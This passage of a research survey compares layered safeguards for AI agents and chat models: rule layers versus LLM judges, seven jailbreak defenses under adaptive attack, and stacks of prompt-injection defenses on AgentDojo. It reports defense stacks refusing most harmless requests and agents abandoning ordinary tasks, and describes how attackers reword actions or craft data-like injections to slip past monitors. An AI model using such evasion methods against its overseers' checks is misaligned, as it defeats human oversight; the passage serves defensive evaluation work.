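| Two judges | Missed | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 | 0.43 | 6 of 6 |
| Rules and a judge | Caught | 1.80–2.13 | 1.06–1.36 | 0.00 | 0 of 4 |
| Rules and a judge | Missed | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 | 0.01 | 0 of 4 |

Adding judges helped only a little. Under strict scoring, the four judges together were equivalent to 1.65 layers, and they all missed the same 19 dangerous actions. The rules caught 17 of those 19.

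Yang also took each possible set of three judges and compared adding the rules as a fourth layer with adding the remaining judge. Under strict scoring, the rules caught between 17 and 28 of the actions that the three judges had missed, while the remaining judge caught between 0 and 13. The difference was smaller under lenient scoring. For each of the three sets that include GPT-5.5, the rules caught 3 missed actions and the remaining judge caught none. For the set without GPT-5.5, the rules caught 22 and GPT-5.5 caught 21.

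The difference shrinks because GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, compared with 2 to 17 for the other judges. It is by far the best judge if escalations count as catches, with a miss rate of 1.4%, but an ordinary one if they count as misses, with a rate of 9.8%. Yang writes that the choice of scoring reversed five conclusions, but "reversed" is too strong for some of them. For example, the value of adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge only fell from 21 actions to 13.

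The right scoring depends on what happens after an escalation, and the study has no data on that. Lenient scoring assumes that a person reviews every escalated action and decides correctly. Strict scoring is the safer choice for an agent that runs unattended, like the ones that sort GitHub issues.

### A better set of rules that added nothing

AgentTrust has an optional set of extra rules for cloud services. Under strict scoring, these rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when Yang combined the expanded rule layer with each set of three judges, the stack caught exactly the same actions as it had with the original rules. In the external collection, all four judges had already caught every dangerous action that the extra rules newly blocked.

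Improving the rules also made them look less independent of the judges. On the external collection, the rules and a judge together had been equivalent to 1.75 to 2.05 independent layers, and this fell to 1.56 to 1.88 with the new rules. The new rules missed fewer cases, but the number missed by both the rules and a judge stayed the same, so the judges also missed a larger share of the cases the rules still missed.

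The crude blocklist, by contrast, missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions on its own but caught two or three that each set of three judges had missed. A layer's miss rate is therefore a poor measure of what it would add to an existing stack. A more useful test is to run the candidate layer on the dangerous actions that the current stack lets through. Yang tested only one set of extra rules, though, and warns against concluding that new rules always catch what judges already catch. The cloud rules would still be useful to someone who runs no judge.

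### Judges from different vendors

In Yang's results, adding a second judge from another company, in the hope that it would make different mistakes, brought little benefit. Under strict scoring, pairs of Claude models were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and pairs of GPT-5.5 with a Claude model were worth 1.34 to 1.44. This small advantage is doubtful because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older run with no record of the model version or settings. Yang then tested a judge from DeepSeek on two of the three collections, recording the version on every call. Its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two Claude models.

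Larger studies of other tasks also find that models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to checks on agent actions, because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both are wrong. Two judges that both let a dangerous action run have made the same mistake by definition, so the relevant measure for a stack of checks is how often both are wrong at once.

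*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduces a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Across 130 models, the overlap grew with capability, even between models from different developers. Nine models used as graders also gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models both deserve higher scores and resemble accurate graders. Adjusting for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. An LLM judge may therefore score an agent too highly when the agent runs on a similar model.

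The closest comparison with Yang's judges comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, close to the median of 0.43 that Yang found on a very different task. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes:

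effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is their mean correlation. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%). Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

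Effective votes and equivalent layers measure different things, because a panel decides by majority while a stack stops an action as soon as any layer blocks it. In a panel, correlated weaker judges can outvote the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Adding a layer to a stack never raises its joint miss rate, because one block is enough to stop an action.

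Combining layers also produces more false alarms, because any layer can block a safe action. When Yang repeated the study with a different version of Claude Sonnet as the judge, the judge alone raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 safe actions (20%), and adding layers cannot lower that number.

### Why separate checks fail together

Judges might miss the same actions because their developers trained them on similar data or because some actions are hard for anyone to recognize. Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and choosing the output by vote.

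Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version ran on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 that the published failure rates imply if the versions had failed independently.

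About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one version. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true on a computer with limited precision. Versions from the two universities often failed on the same inputs, so the shared failures weren't confined to students with the same teachers.

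The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that the result would hold for others. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with coding agents in place of students. The agents write the programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and the acceptance test and statistics are the original ones. Ghanem (2026) reports in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that two such replications that year found substantial shared failure.

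Shared training isn't needed to explain such results. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that varying difficulty is enough. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose version would fail on input x. If two versions come from programmers chosen at random, the chance that both fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the joint failure rate under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands on tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands on tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land on tails with probability 0.25. The true probability is 0.5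 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, even though neither coin influences the other.

A difference as small as 0.01 matters more when failures are rare. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails on about 1 input in 5,000, and the designers want a voting system that fails on fewer than 1 in a billion. That would take 5 versions if they failed independently, but 17 if inputs varied in difficulty as Eckhardt and Lee assumed. They invented that pattern of difficulty for illustration because no measurements existed yet.

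The formula assumes that the same inputs are hard for both versions. Ghanem writes it for two systems that find different things difficult. Applied to two layers that miss action x with probabilities a(x) and b(x), it gives

joint miss rate = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b).

If actions that are hard for one layer are also hard for the other, the covariance is positive and the joint miss rate exceeds the product of the two layers' miss rates. If different actions are hard for each layer, the covariance can be zero or negative. Littlewood and Miller made a similar argument about software in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), showing that building versions by different methods lowers the chance that they fail together. Text patterns and language models are very different methods, which would explain why the rules and the judges overlap so little. Ghanem adds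 that deterministic tools provide independence only for the kinds of fault they cover.

Yang tried to measure how much of the overlap between judges' misses comes from the difficulty of the actions. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it, a method taken from the study of jailbreak defenses in the next section. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on how escalations were scored and whether the rules were included in the difficulty score. That range is too wide to settle the question, and the unexplained share doesn't prove that the judges reason in the same way.

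Kohli found a much smaller effect. On the main dataset, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the items into finer difficulty levels. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and the items people disagree about may not be the ones models get wrong.

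Yang also tested whether the judges shared a weakness for disguised commands, such as encoded ones, which would make pairs of judges miss these commands together more often than other actions. Pairs missed them together less often, but each pair had at most three joint misses among the disguised commands, so the test could have detected only a strong effect.

Which layer to add next depends on why the checks miss the same cases. If similar training causes the shared misses, a judge trained on different data should help. If the text of the action doesn't reveal the danger, another judge will have the same trouble, and the checks need more information, such as the user's original request.

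### Limits of the result for rules

Yang claims only that the study detected no link between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, not that they are independent. With so few joint misses, that is weak evidence of independence, so Yang also ran a test that could have supported it directly. The test uses the odds ratio, which compares the odds that a judge misses an action when the rules also miss it with the odds when the rules catch it. Independence gives a ratio of 1, and to pass, a pair's whole 90% interval had to lie between 0.5 and 2. Under lenient scoring, no pair passed. The interval was 0.31 to 10.02 for the rules and GPT-5.5, and 0.36 to 1.35 for the rules and Sonnet. All four pairs passed an easier test, but so did a pair of judges whose errors were clearly correlated, so Yang discarded that test as uninformative.

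The correlation of almost zero is also partly due to combining the three collections. Under lenient scoring, the median correlation between the rules and a judge was −0.08 on the internal collection, where the developers had tuned the rules, and 0.09 and 0.10 on the other two. When Yang compared misses within each collection and then combined the results, the four odds ratios for the rules and a judge were between 1.7 and 4.0. None was statistically significant, but all were above 1, so a modest tendency to miss the same actions is quite possible. For pairs of judges, the same method gave ratios between 7 and 43. The evidence that judges share more misses with each other than with the rules is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the rules miss actions independently of the judges.

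The rules' low overall miss rate also depends on familiar test cases. On the external collection, they missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions (53%). At that rate, the rules let through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two layers' misses are independent. A company whose agents manage cloud accounts should expect results closer to those on the external collection than to the combined figure of 13.4%, unless it writes rules for its own systems.

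All three collections come from the project that produced AgentTrust, so Yang added a test on 558 risky shell scripts from another team's benchmark, RedCode-Exec. Under strict scoring, the rules missed 77% of the scripts and the three Claude judges missed between 60% and 73%. Yang compares pairs with different floors on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence.

| Actions (strict scoring) | Two judges | Rules and a judge |
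|---|---|---|
| The three AgentTrust collections | 0.08–0.33 | 0.86–1.10 |
| RedCode-Exec scripts | 0.11–0.19 | 0.43–0.49 |

The rules' misses still overlapped less with a judge's than two judges' misses did with each other, but the difference was much smaller. The scale doesn't show how many more dangerous scripts a stack would catch with the rules added, and the rules alone missed more scripts than any of the judges. Difficulty explained most of the overlap between the rules and the judges on these scripts, although one of the three pairs remained correlated after Yang allowed for it. The miss rates may be high partly because Yang expected a block on every script and counted a warning as a miss.

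Yang's dual role calls for caution because the developer of a rule layer benefits from evidence that rule layers are useful. The paper does much to offset this by listing seven conclusions that Yang withdrew during the analysis, including the claim that the rules and the judges are independent. Anyone can also recompute the main statistics from the published verdicts. But some of the actions aren't public, so outsiders can't fully check whether the actions suit the rules unusually well.

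The models also changed during the study. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each call. A later run with fixed versions produced quite different miss rates. Sonnet 5 had missed 95 dangerous actions under lenient scoring, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. But the rules with a judge were again worth about two layers, and two judges were again worth 1.2 to 1.4 under strict scoring. This contrast seems more stable than any single judge's miss rate, which can go out of date when a vendor changes the model.

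No layer in the study received a user's instructions or the earlier steps of a session, so these miss rates don't cover failures like the one in Summer Yue's inbox, where the danger depended on what the user had said.

The figures are also a poor guide to a deliberate attack. As Yang points out, someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it. Against such actions, the joint miss rate for the rules and Opus would rise from 1.3% to 10.5%, even if the new wording did not mislead the judge.

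## Seven jailbreak defenses measured together

Yang tested defenses on a fixed set of actions, but a real attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed simulated such attackers to test seven defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Their tests didn't involve agents, but Yang could find no other earlier measurement of correlated failure within a stack of defenses.

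Yang cites the August 2026 version, which had two more authors and a different title, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*. That version reported correlations between 0.30 and 0.75 for fifteen pairs of defenses. The November revision reports different numbers and adds a control that changes how the correlations should be interpreted.

### Three questions about two defenses

Suppose an attacker has ten harmful requests, numbered 1 to 10, and faces two defenses. Defense A blocks text that looks garbled, and defense B blocks text that seems to ask for something harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed ask three separate questions about such a pair, and the last column gives invented answers.

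| Question | Test | Requests that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Are the same requests vulnerable? | Attack A alone, then B alone | 4, 5, 6 |
| Do both defenses fail on the same text? | Show each wording from those attacks to both | 5 |
| What gets through the assembled stack? | Attack A and B together | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The attacker targets each defense separately and gets requests 1 to 6 past A and requests 4 to 9 past B. Request 4 gets past both defenses, but with different wordings, and A would have blocked the wording that got past B. Only request 5 has a wording that gets past both.

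An attacker who faces both defenses at once can look for wordings that get past both, and may then succeed with requests 4 and 6. Even request 7 may get through, because finding a wording that works is partly luck and the earlier attack on A may have missed one.

The three tests give joint miss rates of 30%, 10% and 40% for the same two defenses. Only the rate measured with both defenses on the same text should be used in the formula for correlated errors, and even that rate can't be used to predict how well an attacker will do by searching for new text.

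### The defenses and the attacks

The study used 100 harmful requests and two small open models from 2023, Vicuna and Llama 2. Vicuna is easy to jailbreak, while Llama 2 refuses far more often. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every attack three times with new random choices each time, and an automated grader classified each answer as harmful or not.

The study used two kinds of adaptive attack. One is a genetic search, which generates many candidate prompts, keeps the most promising and recombines them. In the other, a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt. The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidates per request, compared with 24 for the rewriting model.

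The table gives the results on Vicuna. Each attack figure covers 300 attempts. A false refusal is a harmless request that gets no answer, whether a defense blocked it or the model declined.

| Defense | How it works | Genetic search succeeds | Rewriting model succeeds | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks statistically improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
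| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual surface features | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies the model's internal activity at an early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Does the same at a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Alters several copies of the prompt and follows the majority response | 65% | 19% | 20% |
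| Guard model | Uses a separate language model to classify the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The first five defenses made no detectable difference against the genetic search. The aggregator helped a little, and only the guard model stopped most attacks.

### Two attacks on an undefended model

When the genetic search attacked each defense separately, the fifteen pairs that excluded the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the defenses share blind spots.

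As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no defense. The results of any two runs correlated at 0.620 on average, which shared blind spots in defenses could not explain. Five of the fifteen defense pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026. The three correlations between undefended runs differed by up to 0.094, so no pair measurably exceeded the control. The rewriting model led to the same conclusion, with a control of 0.296 and a largest excess of 0.030.

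This doesn't make the defenses independent. It means that the study can't attribute their shared failures to anything the defenses have in common.

Much of the correlation arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a request's difficulty by how often it succeeded against the undefended model. Holding difficulty constant lowered the average correlation among the fifteen pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. In a statistical model of the same data, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for software in 1985. Its size depends on the setting. Difficulty accounted for 48% of the correlation when the rewriting model was used, and for 34% when the genetic search attacked Llama 2.

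The comparison with the control also provides little information about pairs in which both defenses stop a good share of attacks. Most of the defenses barely affected the genetic search, so attacking two of them was much like attacking the undefended model twice. For that reason alone, we would expect a correlation near 0.62.

Pairs that included the guard model had much lower correlations, between 0.014 and 0.110, because the guard blocked nearly everything and left few failures for the two defenses to share. A designer who chose the least correlated pair would get the guard plus a defense that added almost nothing.

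Errors in grading don't seem to explain the main result. The automated grader's verdict changed on 4.7% of repeated calls. One of the researchers labeled 618 answers by hand and judged more of them harmful than the graders had. With the hand labels included, the control fell to 0.594 and no pair was above it.

### The same text shown to every defense

Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from eight genetic searches, one against each of the seven defenses and one against the undefended model. They then ran all 800 through every defense to find out whether the defenses fail on the same prompts.

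The likelihood filter examines the text and the early-layer probe examines the model's internal activity, but neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Both passed on whatever Vicuna answered, so they had a correlation of 1.000 with each other and with no defense at all. The token-anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786.

The settings partly explain this inactivity. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the two filters and the two probes to block about 1% of ordinary text. Stricter settings would stop more attacks, but also more harmless requests. This test covers only one of the three repeats, so there is no estimate of how much its results vary.

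The number of attacks a defense blocks can be a poor measure of how much it protects. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those for no defense, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but its correlation with no defense was 0.520, so it was stopping prompts that would have worked.

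On Llama 2, the search succeeded on 50% of requests when it attacked through the aggregator, compared with 15% when it attacked the undefended model. Most of the increase came from the search finding better prompts. In the repeat where the researchers tested the aggregator's prompts on the undefended model, 42% of them worked there too, so the 15% had understated how vulnerable that model was.

### Attacks on the assembled stack

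The next table compares three figures for stacks of defenses on Vicuna under the genetic search. The prediction is the share of requests on which each defense in the stack failed when it was attacked alone.

| Stack | Best single defense | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
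| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |

With all seven defenses, too few attacks succeeded for a useful comparison. Each of the other stacks let through more attacks than predicted. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger defense alone. The six-defense stack beat its strongest defense by about 7 points, but the predicted gain was 17.

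Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the defenses, which separate tests can't detect. For the pairs, luck in the search is a simpler explanation, and their own control supports it. One search of the undefended model succeeds on 74% of requests. Two searches with a correlation of 0.62 would both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.667,

or about 67%. So combining two separate runs underestimates a single attack by about 7 points even when there is no defense. The shortfalls for the four pairs were 6.7 to 8.7 points. Combining six runs should lower the prediction further, because a request drops out whenever any one of the searches is unlucky. Whatever the cause, a defender who relies on separate tests will expect too much of the stack.

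The August version had found the opposite. It predicted that 19% of requests would get past the six-defense stack, but a direct attack got none through. The result may have changed partly because the August version set its filter thresholds on the same harmless prompts it later used for testing. With thresholds set on outside text, attacks on that version's token-anomaly filter succeeded 64% of the time instead of 35%. The reversal is a reason for caution about the size of the revised shortfall, which also comes from one set of requests and small models.

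### False refusals in the full stack

Interactions between defenses are much clearer in the results for harmless requests. When the seven defenses were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single defense had refused, so stacking did more than combine the individual refusals.

Luck in a search can't explain this difference, since nobody optimized the harmless requests and all three repeats gave the same result. The likely cause is that some defenses change the input to others. The priming prompt alters the model's instructions and the aggregator alters the request, and both changes affect the internal activity that the probes read.

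The defenses' refusals overlapped when tested alone, which would have kept the combined refusal rate below the 81% predicted if they had refused independently. Interactions between the defenses offset that reduction. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, from an over-refusal benchmark, the full stack refused 99.5%, compared with a predicted 90%.

Without the guard model, the remaining defenses refused 82% of the harmless requests and let through 57% of the attacks. On Llama 2, the seven-defense stack stopped all 300 attacks but also refused every harmless prompt in both sets. Llama 2 already refused half of the first set with no defenses, so the stack added only the other half of the refusals in that set.

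### How the attacker changes the result

The guard model let through 3% of attacks from the genetic search and 19% from the rewriting model. The rewriting model tried about one thirtieth as many prompts, so more attempts can't explain its higher success rate. It changed requests into forms that the guard classified as harmless, while the genetic search mostly produced text that the guard recognized as a jailbreak.

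A defender who had run only the genetic search would have expected about a sixth as many failures as the rewriting model caused. An attacker can also use both methods, and at least one of them succeeded in 64 of the 300 matched attempts against the guard (21%).

The likelihood filter varied even more. It blocked every prompt in an attack that added the same machine-generated string to each request, but none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search. Tested only against the first attack, it would seem to need no second layer. Its correlation with any other defense also depends on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore want every measure of diversity reported with the stack, the attack and the target model, and they treat a result from a weak attacker as an upper bound on diversity.

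The usual calculations of how often defenses fail together assume a fixed mix of inputs. An attacker can instead send only inputs that get past every defense, as Guan did against Copilot's three runtime controls.

Other research confirms that defenses with good test results can fail against adaptive attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of these defenses had found attack success rates near zero. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) describe a staged attack that succeeded 71% of the time against a pipeline of safeguards that had held earlier attacks to a 0% success rate.

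### What applies to agents

The percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents. The study covers single exchanges with chat models from 2023, which had no tools, memory or later sessions. The user was also the attacker, unlike in an indirect prompt injection, so a defense against injection has different evidence to work with.

The test on shared text works only for agent defenses that receive the same input, such as Yang's rules and judges. Researchers can still test layers at different stages by attacking each layer separately or attacking the whole agent. The EchoLeak and Comment and Control attacks targeted whole products, and their results show what the combined defenses let through but not how often.

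Evaluators can easily apply the undefended control to agents by running the same cases with no defense. Otherwise, they may credit a defense with stopping actions that would have failed anyway. They can also repeat each attack to measure how much two runs agree by themselves, so that they don't mistake easy cases for a weakness that two layers share. The control also limits how directly one can compare studies. Yang's multiplication-equivalent layers, for instance, would be misleading here, because 26% of attacks fail with no defense, and even a defense that does nothing would appear to stop them.

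The finding about false refusals is probably relevant too, since agent defenses also change what later layers receive. SafeHarness rewrites suspicious text and withdraws tools, and AgentWard's risk markers make later checks stricter. Each of these measures may be reasonable alone, but together they may block ordinary tasks. Only tests of the assembled agent can measure this effect, and *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports such tests for 13 defenses.

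Strong defenses can also leave too few failures to estimate correlations. On Llama 2, the undefended attack succeeded so rarely that the three comparisons between runs ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, too wide a range to serve as a control. Direct tests of a good stack have the same problem. If it lets through one attack in a thousand, 300 independent attempts would reveal no failures about 74% of the time.

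## What happened when 66 combinations of defenses were tested

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a full stack of defenses refused harmless requests that no single defense had refused, but they tested chat models, which only had to produce an answer. An agent also has to carry names, file numbers and exact wording from one step to the next, so a defense that alters text can do more damage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 published defenses against indirect prompt injection on one agent in *DefenseComposer*, alone and in stacks of up to four, and traced how the stacks made harmless tasks fail.

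### Defenses, tasks and measures

Nine of the 13 defenses change or filter the text the model receives. Two act when the agent uses tools. ToolFilter limits which tools are available, and TaskShield checks each proposed call against the user's task. PromptArmor and CommandSans clean the content that tools return. Up to four defenses can be stacked in 19,045 ways, counting different orders separately. Chen and colleagues picked five stacks of four that together include all 13 defenses, then tested these and every smaller stack made by removing defenses from them. Including the undefended agent, they tested 66 configurations.

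The agent ran an older model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated accounts for banking, travel, office work and the workplace chat app Slack. With each configuration, the agent did 40 runs on harmless tasks and 240 under attack, 40 for each of six ways of wording an injection. These tests account for 18,480 of the study's 26,222 runs. The rest cover adaptive attacks, repairs, other models and a second benchmark.

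An attack counts as successful only if the agent does exactly what the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues also recorded how often the agent completed the user's task, both with and without an attack. Another measure is the share of attacked runs in which the attack succeeded or the agent called any tool that can change something, such as one that sends a message. The user asked for many of those calls, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean the agent is safer.

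The extra measures matter because an agent that does nothing can't carry out an attack. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) examined cases on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where a defense lowered attack success by more than irrelevant details of the test setup could explain. In 35% to 69% of the attacks stopped in those cases, the agent made no tool call, which counts as a failed attack on that benchmark. *CT0* (2026) similarly reports that a single guard on AgentDojo cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64 but also cut completed harmless tasks from 23 to 13 of 32.

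### From 80% of harmless tasks to 5%

The two-defense stack in the table combines ToolFilter with Delimiters, which marks where outside content begins and ends. The four-defense stack consists of Spotlighting, which inserts markers into outside text, followed by PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans.

| Configuration | Harmless tasks completed | Attacked tasks completed | Attack success | Attacked runs with a state-changing call or successful attack | Tokens (undefended = 1) |
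|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% | 53.9% | 1.00 |
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% | 47.9% | 0.60 |
| TaskShield and CommandSans | 50.0% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 27.4% | 3.03 |
| Four defenses | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.14 |

With four defenses, the agent completed 2 of 40 harmless tasks. In 240 attacked runs, it never called a tool that could change anything, so it couldn't have sent a message or moved money for an attacker or the user. It presumably gave up early on harmless tasks, since those runs averaged 10.8 seconds, compared with 15.2 seconds for the undefended agent, even though it used three times as many tokens. Its attack success rate of zero is therefore little evidence that it could resist an attack while still doing its tasks.

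With the two-defense stack, the agent completed only one fewer of the original 40 harmless tasks than it did undefended, but that figure probably understates the loss. Chen and colleagues later tested 40 more harmless tasks. Subtracting the original results from the combined ones shows that the agent completed 25 of the new tasks with the stack and 31 without it, a drop of 15 percentage points. The stack also lowered completion by 15 points on each of two other models, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

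The near-total collapse in task completion under the four-defense stack seems to be specific to Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the same AgentDojo tasks, the defended agent completed 47.5% with Qwen-Max and 50.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at least 30 points below the undefended rates. On Gemini, the most common visible symptom was a tool request in the wrong format, so that model may have been unusually bad at producing valid requests from altered text. On the second benchmark, DTap, the defended agent completed 40% of harmless tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, half the undefended rate.

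Chen and colleagues conclude that the number of defenses is a poor guide for choosing a stack. They kept only the configurations that no other beat on completed tasks, attack success and tokens together. Eight of the nine defended configurations that remained had one or two defenses. When they replaced attack success with state-changing calls, a broader measure, six of the remaining configurations had three defenses. The case for small stacks is therefore weaker for an operator who wants the agent to change as little as possible while it reads untrusted material.

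The absolute percentages also depend on the setup. CaMeL, a redesigned agent that keeps untrusted data from directing its plan, completed 30.0% of harmless tasks in this study. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) cites an earlier result of 77% on the same benchmark.

### Attacks written for each stack

The fixed attacks in the table rarely succeeded even without a defense, and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 0.8% of them did. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote new attacks for three stacks, using knowledge of each stack's defenses and their order. They ran 100 attacks against each stack and repeated them with no defense.

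| Stack | Attack success with the stack | Same attacks with no defense | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 8.0% | 18.0% | 56% |
| TaskShield and CommandSans | 11.0% | 44.0% | 75% |
| Four defenses | 8.0% | 14.0% | 43% |

The four-defense stack and the pair with ToolFilter both reached 8.0%, so the lost work brought no extra protection here. But each stack faced different attacks, so the equal rates don't mean the two are equally strong. TaskShield and CommandSans reduced the rate the most from its undefended level, although they let through the most attacks.

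The four-defense results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The agent never called a state-changing tool under the fixed attacks, but 39% of runs under the tailored attacks included such a call or a successful attack. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though the tailored attacks may have used tasks on which the stack still worked.

Chen and colleagues did select such tasks for another test, in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for attacks automatically. It had up to five attempts per task and received the results of earlier ones. It got past each stack on one task, out of ten tasks for two of the stacks and eight for TaskShield with CommandSans. Many of the attacks resembled ordinary data, such as an updated billing detail, so defenses that look for commands had little to detect. The attack that beat the four-defense stack failed when the researchers repeated it once without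 defenses. That may be chance, or the defenses may have changed the text in a way that helped the attack.

Defenses used alone face the same trade-off between security and useful work. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacking model against seven of them. Those that resisted its attacks better generally reduced the amount of work the agent completed.

### What went wrong at the handoffs

To find out why the four-defense stack failed, three of the researchers examined the 38 harmless tasks that failed under it. They compared each run with runs of the same task under the single defenses and smaller stacks.

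| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Only the combined defenses caused the failure | 18 |
| One defense changed information that another needed | 12 |
| A single defense also caused the failure alone | 6 |
| Unclear | 2 |

Interactions between defenses thus account for 30 of the 38 failures (79%). The share may be lower in other stacks, because Chen and colleagues chose this one for its extreme results. The undefended agent failed 8 of the 40 tasks, so at least 6 of the 38 failures were on tasks that the agent failed with or without defenses. None of the labels identifies those tasks.

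The researchers then studied individual handoffs in several stacks, using another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They found three kinds of failure.

**Lost information.** A user asked the agent to post an exact sentence to the Slack channel with the most members. A paraphrasing defense, which rewrites text to disrupt hidden instructions, reworded the request, so the agent chose the right channel but posted the wrong sentence. Giving both the agent and TaskShield the original request fixed the wording. In the same task, TaskShield blocked the message when it hadn't received the membership lists that justified the choice of channel. This happened even when TaskShield was the only defense, so missing information can cause a checker to fail without interference from another defense.

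**Incompatible order.** Another task was to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. CommandSans ignores text shorter than eight characters, so it would normally have left the seven-character title alone. But Spotlighting ran first and inserted markers that lengthened the title to 23 characters. CommandSans then treated "Help" as an instruction and deleted it, so the agent wrote only "me". When CommandSans ran before Spotlighting, the agent copied the title correctly, both in the first comparison and in three repeats.

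**Over-broad cleaning.** In a third task, the agent had to add text to the file with ID 3. Spotlighting added its marker to both ordinary text and the ID. The agent passed the altered ID to the file tool, which found no such file. Exempting file IDs from marking solved the problem. In a related test, exempting them from CommandSans instead did not help, because by then the IDs no longer looked like numbers.

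Each defense worked as designed in the second and third tasks. The same kind of gap that lets an attack through can therefore also stop harmless work. The text still fits the next step's input format but no longer has the exact value the step needs.

### Repairing a handoff or removing a defense

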